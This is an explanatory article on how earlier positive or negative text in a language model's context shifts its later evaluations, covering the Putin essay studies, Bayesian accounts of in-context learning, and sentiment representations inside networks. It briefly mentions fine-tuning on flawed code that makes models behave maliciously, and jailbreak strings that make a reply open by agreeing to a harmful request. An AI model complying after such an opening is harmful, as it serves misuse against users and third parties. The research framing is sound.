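# Context-window effects in language models: how earlier positive or negative text shifts later evaluations

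## What the context window is and what counts as an evaluation

A user asks a language model to write a favourable essay about a politician and then asks for the model's true view of him. The model rates the politician higher than it would have without the essay.

The context window is all the text a model can take into account when it produces its next piece of output, including its own earlier answers. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write essays about Vladimir Putin. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the model rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after praising him than after criticising him, when it was nominally free to choose which essay to write. Researchers disagree about whether such a shift is a by-product of how models predict text, as the name "context-window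 effect" implies, or a sign of something closer to a change of mind.

### Predicting one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution (called sampling), adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so each token becomes input for the ones that follow. A 600-word essay takes roughly 800 such steps.

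A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. The network gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the software assigns it a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the next token has to be a rating, "3" and "4" are the only serious candidates, and "3" scores one unit higher. The model then answers "3" about 88% of the time at T = 0.5, 73% at T = 1, and 62% at T = 2.

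The same model can give different ratings to the same question after the same text, because each rating is a single random draw. Researchers can ask many times and average the ratings, or read the probabilities directly if the provider exposes them, usually as log-probabilities (natural logarithms, so that 0.73 becomes about −0.31). Jurafsky and Martin get a sentiment judgment from such probabilities by giving a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The same method works for a rating from 1 to 7, where weighting each rating by its probability gives an average without any sampling. Some recent reasoning models, including GPT-5, offer neither log-probabilities nor a choice of temperature, so researchers have to sample repeatedly.

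### How a chat becomes one text

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, describes how the library converts a list of messages, each with a role, into this sequence. "System" messages carry standing instructions and usually come first, "user" messages come from the person, and "assistant" messages come from the model. The software joins the messages end to end and inserts control tokens that mark whose turn it is and where it starts or stops. For many models, it then adds a marker at the end to open the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Each model learns its own marker conventions in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, use different markers even though they descend from the same base model.

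The model's own answers also become part of the context window. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request is "independent and stateless", and that to continue a conversation they should append the model's previous output to the next input. Newer interfaces do this automatically, but the earlier tokens are still part of the input, and OpenAI charges for them again on every turn. So when GPT-4o rates Putin, the essay it just wrote is part of the prompt, along with the user's question.

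Nothing in this arrangement checks who wrote an assistant message. A developer can write one by hand, or write the start of a reply and let the model finish it, which is called prefilling. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) use this point to criticize the Putin experiments in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, arguing that all the text in the window can influence the output, whoever wrote it. Still, the role markers are tokens too, so a model could respond differently to the same essay under an "assistant" label than under a "user" label, but this has to be tested by experiment.

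Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompting does not update them, as Jurafsky and Martin explain; it changes only the context and the network's momentary internal activity. A person who has written an essay remembers writing it, but the only trace for the model is the text. If the user deletes the essay, the next answer comes from the state the model started in.

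A transcript is not always a complete record of the window, though. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software normally removes this reasoning before the user's next turn, so only the visible reply carries over. Some OpenAI models can instead use the available reasoning from earlier turns when producing the next answer. Two models might therefore write identical essays but rate the politician from different inputs, because one still has its reasoning about the essay in the window.

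### Evaluations, stances and the baseline

Valence is how positive or negative a text is, either about its subject or in its general tone. An essay in praise of Putin has positive valence, and an essay about the normal distribution has almost none. An evaluation is a rating or judgment that the model gives when asked. It can be a number, a choice between two statements or a paragraph of prose.

A model's numeric rating and its written explanation do not always agree. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate Putin on scales such as one from 1 ("Very Bad") to 7 ("Very Good"), and it replied with a number and some explanation. Occasionally the explanation placed him between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", which is 2.5 on that scale, while the number was 3.5. The researchers had not foreseen this, so they coded both versions and used a composite in their main analysis. The one-point gap is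 a reason not to treat any single number as the model's opinion.

A stance is a position for or against something. Saying that a model's stance has changed is a stronger claim than saying that its evaluation has changed. It means the answer changed because the model revised something like an attitude or a belief. The literature does not consistently distinguish the two. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "stated belief" for whatever the model answers when asked what it believes, and note in a footnote that an internal belief, if there is one, may differ from the stated one.

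The natural baseline for measuring a shift is a fresh context, a new conversation that contains only the question. In practice, a system prompt usually comes before the user's first message, and in a commercial chat product the researcher may not be able to read it. Memory features can also bring in material from earlier conversations. Lehr and colleagues collected their data through the ChatGPT website with memory switched off. To keep their four questions about Putin from affecting one another, they edited each question into the next one after it was answered and ran it again. This removed the previous question and answer from the context window but kept the essay.

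In the baseline condition used by Lehr and colleagues, the model first wrote a neutral essay about the normal distribution, so the context was not strictly fresh. An empty context would have differed from the other conditions in length and form as well as valence, and the neutral essay kept length and form roughly constant. But this comparison cannot show whether writing any essay at all changes the rating. In pilot runs, Lehr and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o's ratings drifted between days and between accounts, so that one account might rate Putin more harshly for an afternoon. They therefore ran the positive, neutral and negative versions together, on the same account and the same day, to avoid mistaking this drift for an effect of the essays.

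### Writing the shift down

Geng and colleagues give the comparison a compact form. Let x be the question, y the answer and c the text that has accumulated before the question. A shift is then a change in the distribution of answers:

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

The left side is the distribution when nothing precedes the question, and the right side is the distribution after c. The parallel shift for actions replaces y with a, the tool that the model chooses to use in a task.

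The definition concerns distributions of answers, and a change in a distribution may not show up in individual answers. If the probability of answering "support" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after the model reads a critical text, "support" is still the most likely answer, and someone who asks once before and once after will often see no difference. A graded scale can detect changes that a yes-or-no question misses. Geng and colleagues used both a choice between a supporting and an opposing statement and a rating from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

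They also had to decide which direction of change in the ratings counts as positive. They take the difference d = y_post − y_init and multiply it by +1 if the initial rating was below 50 and by −1 if it was above. A move from 30 to 45 scores +15, and a move from 80 to 60 scores +20, because both go against the model's initial leaning. This suits a study of persuasion but can mislead in a study of valence. If a model starts at 70 and reads a text praising the position, a rise to 90 scores −20, even though the rating moved in the direction the text favors. To measure a context-window effect, the sign has to come from the text. The simplest measure is the average rating after praise minus the average rating after criticism, with a baseline between them to show which text moved the ratings.

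The formula also doesn't show why the answer distribution changes. A factual correction, a hint about what the user wants to hear, or an essay of pure flattery can each change it, and all three count as c.

### Where the term comes from

Lehr and colleagues introduced the term "context window effect" in the January 2025 preprint of their paper to name an explanation they wanted to rule out. They wrote that when the window contains text with a valence, "subsequent text may tend toward the same valence" because models generate text by prediction. Lehr put it more plainly in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025), saying that if the window contains positivity toward Putin, the tokens the model predicts next may be statistically more likely to be positive too. The preprint's supplement describes the effect a little more loosely, as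 "content or valence" leaking from earlier in the conversation into the ratings. The distinction between content and valence matters because an essay contains arguments and facts as well as a tone, and a change in rating caused by the arguments is different from one caused by the tone.

As part of their definition, they also argue that a context-window effect should not depend on whether the prompt offers the model a choice of essay or orders it to write one. If choice makes a difference, they infer that something besides the context-window effect must be at work. This inference depends on an assumption about how prediction behaves. An offer of choice and an order are different strings of tokens, and whichever one the prompt contains is still in the window when the model gives its rating, so it could affect that rating.

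Cummins and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the term. They write that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis", because whatever a model does in response to a prompt is a function of the text in the window. The window therefore cannot compete with some other explanation of the same behaviour. This is correct as a point about mechanism, but the term can still be used more narrowly for one of the many patterns that context can produce, in which a later evaluation moves toward the valence of earlier text because of how models predict text. The claim that this has happened could be false in a given case, since the rating might not move, might move the other way, or might depend on the evidence in the text rather than its tone.

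Context-window effects are different from running out of room in the window. Every context window has a maximum size, which OpenAI gives as 128,000 tokens for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, input and output together. If a conversation exceeds the limit, the answer may be cut off or the user may get an error message. Some chat products drop the oldest messages to make room, and others replace the early part of the conversation with a summary. The Putin essays were far below the limit. At roughly 800 tokens, one essay fills well under 1% of GPT-4o's window, and less than a thousandth of the 1,050,000 tokens that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists for that newer model.

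In a context-window effect, earlier text influences the answer in a way the user may not want. This can happen even when the prompt tells the model to set that text aside, as Lehr and colleagues' prompts did. The effect differs from what Anthropic calls "context rot", in which models get worse at finding and using information as the text grows longer, so earlier text has too little influence on the answer. Both can occur in a very long conversation. Geng and colleagues had models read as much as 80,000 words before answering, and at that length a weak shift could mean either that the text had little influence on the evaluation or that the model made poor use of what it had read.

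## Why predicting the next token carries tone forward

A writer who praises a politician on one page usually keeps praising him on the next. Newspaper columns, fan sites and campaign speeches mostly keep one attitude throughout, and language models learn to predict from large amounts of text like this. Because the tone of one paragraph is a good guide to the tone of the next, a model that ignored it would predict less accurately.

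### Tone as evidence about the writer

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard mathematical version of this idea. Xie and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. A prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although OpenAI never explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues suggested that this works because documents are coherent. A biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that predicts biographies well has to recognize early on that it is processing a biography, and it can apply the same kind of inference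 to the list.

The idea carries over to attitudes. Let c be the earlier text, y the answer and z the hidden type of document or writer. Then

P(y | c) = Σ_z P(y | c, z) P(z | c)

P(z | c) is the probability that the writer is of type z given the text so far, c, and P(y | c, z) is the probability that this writer would answer y. The prediction is an average of the different writers' answers, weighted by how likely each writer is. By Bayes' rule, P(z | c) is proportional to P(z), the writer's probability before any text, times P(c | z), the probability that this writer would produce the text. Praise raises the weight of writers who tend to praise, and those writers also tend to give high ratings. This happens even if the text contains no information about the politician.

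Ordinary training pushes a model toward this formula. At each position, the training process penalises the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sets out a known result. If each training sequence comes from a source picked at random from some mixture of sources, predicting with the weighted average above gives the lowest average penalty. The result is exact only with unlimited data, unlimited model capacity and perfect optimisation, and real models approximate it to varying degrees. It also covers only the predictions, not how a network computes them internally.

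Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, an ideal predictor settles on the right hidden concept, as long as that concept differs enough from the alternatives. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple generators that step through hidden states and emit a token at each step. The researchers also trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind and found that in-context learning depended on the hidden structure. Human writing is far messier, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof does not extend to arbitrary natural-language prompts.

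### A worked example

Suppose only two kinds of writer exist, an admirer of the politician and a critic. Before any text, the admirer has probability 0.3 and the critic 0.7. Asked for a verdict, the admirer answers "good" with probability 0.8 and the critic with probability 0.2. In a fresh context the predictor answers "good" with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

Now put a favourable essay in the context, one that an admirer is six times likelier to write than a critic. The odds on the admirer were 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by six gives 2.57, which is a probability of 0.72. The chance of "good" becomes

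0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.63.

The answer has moved by 25 percentage points because the predictor's estimate of who is writing has shifted, not because anything about the politician has changed or come to light.

A factor of six is modest for a whole essay. The essay's likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for its individual tokens, so in an essay of 800 tokens, each token needs to be only about 0.2% more likely if the admirer is writing. If each were 1% more likely, the product would be close to 2,900, and the predictor would assign nearly all its probability to the admirer. The predicted probability of "good" would still not exceed 0.8, because that is how often the admirer says "good".

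### Discounting an assigned essay

The calculation changes if the context also contains an instruction to write in the politician's favour. We then have to compare what an admirer and a critic would each write after receiving that instruction. A competent critic who agrees to write a favourable essay will produce one, so the essay is now only weak evidence that the writer is an admirer. It may still be some evidence, since an admirer might write more warmly or know more flattering details. Suppose the ratio drops from 6 to 1.5. The probability that the writer is an admirer then rises only from 0.30 to 0.39, and the chance of "good" from 0.38 to 0.43. The table also covers critical essays, with ratios of 1/6 and 1/1.5.

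| Text in the context | Likelihood ratio, admirer to critic | Probability of admirer | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Praise, the writer's own idea | 6 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Praise, commissioned | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Criticism, the writer's own idea | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Criticism, commissioned | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The gap between praise and criticism is 39 points for spontaneous essays and 10 points for commissioned ones, so a good predictor should discount a commissioned essay heavily. If a model's ratings move a long way after one, text prediction alone doesn't explain the shift. The model might discount the essay poorly, treat the assignment as a hint about what the user wants to hear, or be influenced by the essay's arguments. People might also come to like a subject more after writing in its favour, in which case a faithful predictor of human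 text would reproduce the change.

People also make too little allowance for the circumstances in which a text was written. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had subjects read essays for and against Fidel Castro. Even subjects who knew that a coin toss had decided each writer's side rated the pro-Castro writers as more favourable to Castro. A model trained on text by people who make this error may have learned it too.

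The discount depends on whether the writer had a choice. If an admirer would choose to write praise 90% of the time and a critic 15% of the time, the choice alone gives a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of an admirer. An order to write praise removes that evidence. Pure prediction should therefore produce a larger shift after a chosen essay than after an ordered one, whereas Lehr and colleagues assume in their definition that a context-window effect would be the same in both cases. The role of choice also limits what the discount implies about their 1.5-point gap, since that figure comes from essays the model was nominally free to choose.

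Training experiments provide some evidence that requesting a behaviour can cancel what it would otherwise imply about the model's character. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on computer code with hidden security flaws, which tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. Putting the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, and leaving it out at test time, greatly reduced this wider bad behaviour. A more specific line about code with subtle errors also worked, but a similarly worded line that didn't mention errors did not. The researchers suggest that the added line "explains away" the malice, so training changes the model's character less.

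That is only a parallel, because fine-tuning changes weights and an essay in the prompt does not. The protection is also incomplete. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in experiments with two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, some prompts brought the suppressed behaviour back, especially those that put the network into a state close to its state during training.

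### How closely models follow Bayes' rule

The best recent evidence for the Bayesian account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered in character, for instance as a psychopath. If the model weighs a persona against its default character, then the log-odds of an in-character answer after N examples should be

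b + γN^(1−α),

where b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α describes how quickly additional examples lose force. On a plot, the probability of an in-character answer should stay low at first, climb steeply and then level off. It did, and the formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98. (The full formula has one more term, for direct changes to the network's internal activity.)

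This is impressive, but the researchers had to add the exponent α to the formula as a discount, because each additional example counted for less than the one before. Independent pieces of evidence should add up without a discount, which means α should be 0. They also fitted the formula's parameters to averaged behaviour, and many processes that produce an S-shaped curve would fit well with that much freedom. The result is stronger evidence for the account in general terms than for the claim that the network applies Bayes' rule.

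Other tests give mixed results. *AutoElicit* (2024) compared a model's predictions after seeing medical data with those Bayes' rule would give from the model's own starting assumptions. They matched for a diabetes dataset but not for a heart disease dataset. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* describes controlled tasks in which small networks come close to exact Bayesian predictions. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the account to free-form stories, where a model's estimates move along smooth paths as the story goes on.

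Earlier work on few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples, found patterns that only partly fit this account. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt (majority-label bias) and answers near its end (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. When three quarters of the examples in a sentiment task were labelled "Positive" but the last was "Negative", GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new sentences negative. Majority-label bias seems reasonable, because a document full of one label will probably contain more of it. Recency bias is harder to justify, because the order of independent examples carries no information. It may come from training on ordinary text, where the latest sentence usually matters most to the next one.

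Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It replaces the item to be classified with something empty, such as "N/A", measures which label the prompt already makes more likely, and adjusts for that. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes several successors, including one that uses random words from the task instead of "N/A". But according to *Beyond Performance* (2024), such corrections don't meaningfully improve models trained to follow instructions. A newer method, which estimates the bias from the examples already in the prompt, does much better, though considerable bias remains on some tasks. The problem therefore persists in models after GPT-3, although the 90% figure comes from GPT-3 itself.

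The strongest evidence against the Bayesian account uses text that the model itself produces. In one test, a model sees the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then invents more flips, which are added to the prompt, and predicts again. The invented flips contain no new information, so a Bayesian predictor's average prediction over many runs should stay the same, a requirement called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. After 25 invented flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. After 100, failures were more common. The researchers also found violations with bell-curve data and with short text records of symptoms and diseases, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their models are now old and their tasks artificial,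 but together with Bigelow and colleagues' results, the findings suggest treating Bayes' rule as an approximation that gets worse as the context fills with the model's own output.

### When a model's own text feeds back

In the worked example, suppose nobody assigns a side, so the predictor's own probabilities determine which essay it writes. With the choice probabilities given earlier, it writes praise 37.5% of the time and then answers "good" with probability 0.63. The other 62.5% of the time, it writes criticism and then answers "good" with probability 0.23. Each essay shifts the answer toward its own tone, but the average probability of "good" is still 0.38, so there is no overall drift toward praise or criticism. When a user assigns the side, these shifts no longer average out.

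Even without drift, the first words of the essay may have been chosen at random, and the model then uses them as evidence about the writer. Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call it a delusion when a system takes its own actions as evidence about its task. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns to imitate the expert without that knowledge has to guess. It then treats its guess as a sign that the prize is there, because the opened box always held the prize in the training data. The remedy is to treat the model's actions as interventions, so that it learns from what happens afterwards but not from the choice itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that further training on the correct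 distribution can also remove the delusion, at least in a simplified setting.

Most experiments on this kind of feedback concern mistakes rather than tone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier steps on long tasks. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models did no better unless they used explicit reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 models failed attempts at 8 reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Telling a model that the earlier attempt was wrong did not fully remove the effect, and neither did having the model correctly check the attempt itself. An instruction to set an earlier essay aside may therefore not cancel its influence either.

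Initial confidence protects some models more than others against earlier mistakes in the context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared accuracy on each problem with and without such mistakes. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two was 0.30 after two mistakes and about zero after ten, so by then the model was no more likely to solve problems it had reliably solved before than other problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested on a different set of problems, the correlation was 0.73 after two mistakes.

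Models can also recover from earlier errors. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and made the model continue from there. It openly corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28%. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that every model tested had some ability to recover. Success rates still fell by an average of 78 points in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 42 points in larger ones, while DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, did much better. But a model rating a politician has much less to correct itself against than one solving a math problem, which has a right answer.

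### Why prediction does not fix the direction

So far we have assumed that each writer gives the same answers whatever came before, but the formula doesn't require this, because P(y | c, z) also depends on c. In some documents, praise is evidence that criticism is coming. In a debate transcript, a speech in favour usually comes just before a speech against. Product reviews list the drawbacks after the advantages, and essayists praise an opponent for a paragraph before explaining where he went wrong.

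Suppose that after the favourable essay the predictor assigns probability q to the document being two-sided, in which case the next verdict is "good" only 10% of the time. Otherwise it keeps its earlier estimate of 0.63. The probability of "good" is then 0.63(1 − q) + 0.1q. This falls below the fresh-context value of 0.38 once q exceeds about 0.47, so the praise would lower the rating. A chat contains cues that could raise q, such as a change of speaker or a request to put the essay aside and give a "true" view, which suggests that the essay did not express that view.

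Next-token prediction is therefore compatible with both a rise and a fall in later evaluations. Using it to explain a particular shift requires evidence that the training text, or the model's later training, favours that kind of continuation.

### What assistant training changes

This account applies most directly to a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Companies then post-train the model, adjusting its weights so that its replies in the assistant's turn are more helpful, accurate or otherwise closer to what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the resulting model is still doing a kind of prediction. On this view, the base model can simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. The model then predicts what this character would say next, whereas a base model has to consider every sort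 of writer.

Post-training should make an assistant's evaluations harder to shift. Suppose it gives the critic in the worked example a prior of 0.99. The chance of "good" in a fresh context is then 0.21, and an essay with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises it only to 0.23. A helpful character also writes praise when asked to, so the praise reveals little about its own opinions. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain the results with insecure code. A programmer who inserts a flaw unasked looks malicious, but one who does so on request is following instructions.

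Earlier text still affects replies even after a model has been trained to play a character. Some attacks on chat models use strange strings of text that make a reply open by agreeing to a harmful request. Marks and colleagues argue that after such an opening, the Assistant is most likely to comply. An essay earlier in the context can also shift the Assistant's answer more if post-training has left it with no settled view on the subject.

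Post-training also weakens the mathematical argument because it rewards preferred replies. The resulting probabilities need not match how often anything occurs in real text, so the result about the lowest average penalty no longer applies to them. In the coin-flip tests, Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfied the martingale property less well than the largest GPT-3, which they suggest may be due to instruction training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model captures.

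*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) compared base models with their assistant versions. The experiment placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own earlier turn and measured how that word affected its answer to a different question about the same thing. In the base version of Mistral-7B, a "Yes" made another "Yes" more likely for 93% of question pairs, compared with 48% in the assistant version. From base to assistant, the figure fell from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B. It was 12% in a later assistant built on the same Qwen3 base.

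These percentages measure more than tone. Someone who says that chess is a sport might sensibly deny that it is mainly a hobby, so a reversal can reflect consistency. But the later Qwen3 assistant also changed direction when the questions and inserted answers stayed the same. Its figure was 12% when the system prompt asked it to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, and 81% when Armstrong told it to be a helpful assistant instead.

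## How valence is represented and reused inside the network

Bayes' rule describes what a good predictor should answer after reading praise, but not how a network uses the praise in the essay to produce the rating. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list layer by layer.

### From the essay to the rating

Suppose the essay includes the words "Putin is a brilliant leader, and Russians admire him", and several hundred tokens later the user asks for a rating. The network starts by looking up a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, for each token. At this point the vector for "leader" is the same whatever comes before it. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector, so every position in the text has a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

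new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. At position t, an attention head computes a query vector q_t and compares it with a key vector k_i at each position i up to and including t. It gives position i a weight proportional to

exp(q_t · k_i / √d),

where d is the length of these vectors. It then averages the positions' value vectors, v_i, using these weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the running vector at t. In this way the comma after "leader" can pick up something from "brilliant", and the last position in the prompt can pick up something from both. The vector at that last position determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

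Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so the essay's keys and values are fixed before the network reads the question. The software normally stores them in the KV cache. If the user then asks the model to set the essay aside, the request can only change how later positions use those stored keys and values.

The essay's tone can affect the model's answer in two ways. Some attention heads raise the probability of words that appear in the essay, and others may use a more abstract representation of how positive the essay was.

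### Boosting words already in the text

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It works even on random sequences, but only when A is repeated.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a broader effect that needs no trigger, which they call contextual entrainment: a model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared. Putting a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes raised the probability of that word as the answer. Such tokens usually start with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and a distracting context can multiply these by 10 to 100. Meaning affects the size of the increase. Before a question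 about where Greece is, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" boosted "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" boosted "Asia".

The researchers then searched the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for those responsible, and found 36 for questions about capital cities. Mentioning a distracting capital in the context normally raised its average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 37th. With the 36 heads switched off, it rose only to about 1,290th, and the model's other abilities barely declined. This is good causal evidence, though it concerns city names rather than tone.

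After a favourable essay, entrainment should make words like "brilliant" more likely in a written verdict. It explains a numeric rating less well, because the essay may not contain the number "6", and a question that spells out a scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" puts both ends of the scale in the context.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the test to whole sentences in 26 models, using opinions as well as facts. They showed a model an opinion on one survey question, such as whether it would mind having immigrants as neighbours, then asked a different question, such as how important family is. As expected, the opinion in the prompt became a more likely answer. The opposing opinion on the same subject also became more likely, particularly in larger models, so the effect does not necessarily favour either opinion.

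The models' own answers give a rough idea of how much the side taken in the context matters. When six small models' answers were supportive without any context, they stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive opinion on another question and 73% of the time after an opposing one. Answers that started out opposed stayed opposed 55% of the time after a supportive opinion and 64% of the time after an opposing one. The side therefore made a difference of about nine points, but many answers switched even when the context agreed with them. Larger models copied less, and their answers to the new question drew more on the general character of the context. On this evidence, copying probably matters less for a model like GPT-4o than for the small models in which researchers have studied it most closely.

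### A direction for sentiment

The second route requires the network to represent tone separately from particular words. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found such a representation in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models. One way to find it is to average the running vectors at positive adjectives, do the same at negative adjectives, and subtract:

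v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

The result is a direction v in the space of possible vectors. If v is scaled to length 1, the dot product x · v measures how positive the network's state x is, and x − (x · v)v is the same state with that component removed. The direction captures more than a list of words, since one fitted to only 60 English adjectives also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

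Tigges and colleagues took short film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and erased the sentiment direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Erasing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Although a comma is neither positive nor negative, erasing the sentiment direction only at commas still cut accuracy to 82%.

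Activation patching was used to test whether the commas held information about the sentiment of the phrases before them. In this method, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the internal vectors from one run, and inserts some of them into the other. If the answer changes, the inserted vectors carried information that the answer depends on. Here one prompt said that John loves parties and the other that he hates them, and the model had to predict whether he would feel "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. Patching the phrase but not the commas reduced the gap between the two answers by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. The network seems to summarise a phrase's sentiment at the punctuation mark that ends it.

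Full stops became more important with distance. With nothing between the phrase and the rest of the story, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrase. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 1.15. An 800-token essay is far longer than anything in this test, but if the trend continues, a model answering a question after the essay would get the tone mostly from the summaries at full stops and much less from the adjectives.

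The running vector also contains information about how positive the finished sentence is likely to be. In *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, Gagne and Dayan (2023) trained small models to predict how positive a whole Reddit sentence would be from GPT-2's state partway through it. The predictions were well calibrated and often reversed at the word "but". So a network can represent praise while also representing that criticism is likely to follow.

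### Do good and bad news act at different depths?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used patching to find the layers where valence has its effect. Each of 100 cases has a good version ("I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today"), a bad version with "rejected", and a neutral version about receiving an email. Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral version, inserted vectors from the good or bad version at one layer at a time, and measured how far the next-token prediction shifted towards words such as "congratulations". In three models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect peaked at 53–66% of the network's depth for good news and 14–27% for bad news.

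With 100 cases per condition, the difference is far too large to be chance in any of the three models. It is less certain that the difference reflects valence. The main control is a "flip test", which counts the cases where good news raises the score and bad news lowers it. The three models did this in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases. But these rates are almost exactly the product of the separate success rates for good and bad news (79% × 88% is about 70% for the smallest model), so the test adds little information beyond those rates. It does show that the models respond to more than the topic, but it cannot rule out a response to single words like "rejected", which Venkatesh accepts as a simpler explanation for the early peak.

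The measurement also has problems. Five of the six "negative" words in the score, including "okay" and "noted", are neutral. Other word lists gave the same overall signs, but Venkatesh reports no layer results for them. The paper also defines the peak as the largest change in score without specifying whether a large fall counts. Bad news should lower the score, so if falls count as negative numbers, the "peak" would be a layer where bad news barely lowered the score or even raised it. Venkatesh writes that the pattern is significant for every topic and model, but the table gives p = 0.069 for career news in the largest model.

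Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the running vector while the model processes text, supports only half of the result. Adding the good-news direction made 92–100% of neutral prompts more positive. Adding the bad-news direction had weak effects in two models and the opposite of the expected effect in the third. The experiment is decent evidence that these models carry a usable signal for good news, but the claim about two depths needs replication.

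### Emotion concepts in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the stories about it, then subtracted the average over all the stories. The 171 resulting directions vary mainly by valence and arousal, much as human emotions do in psychologists' maps.

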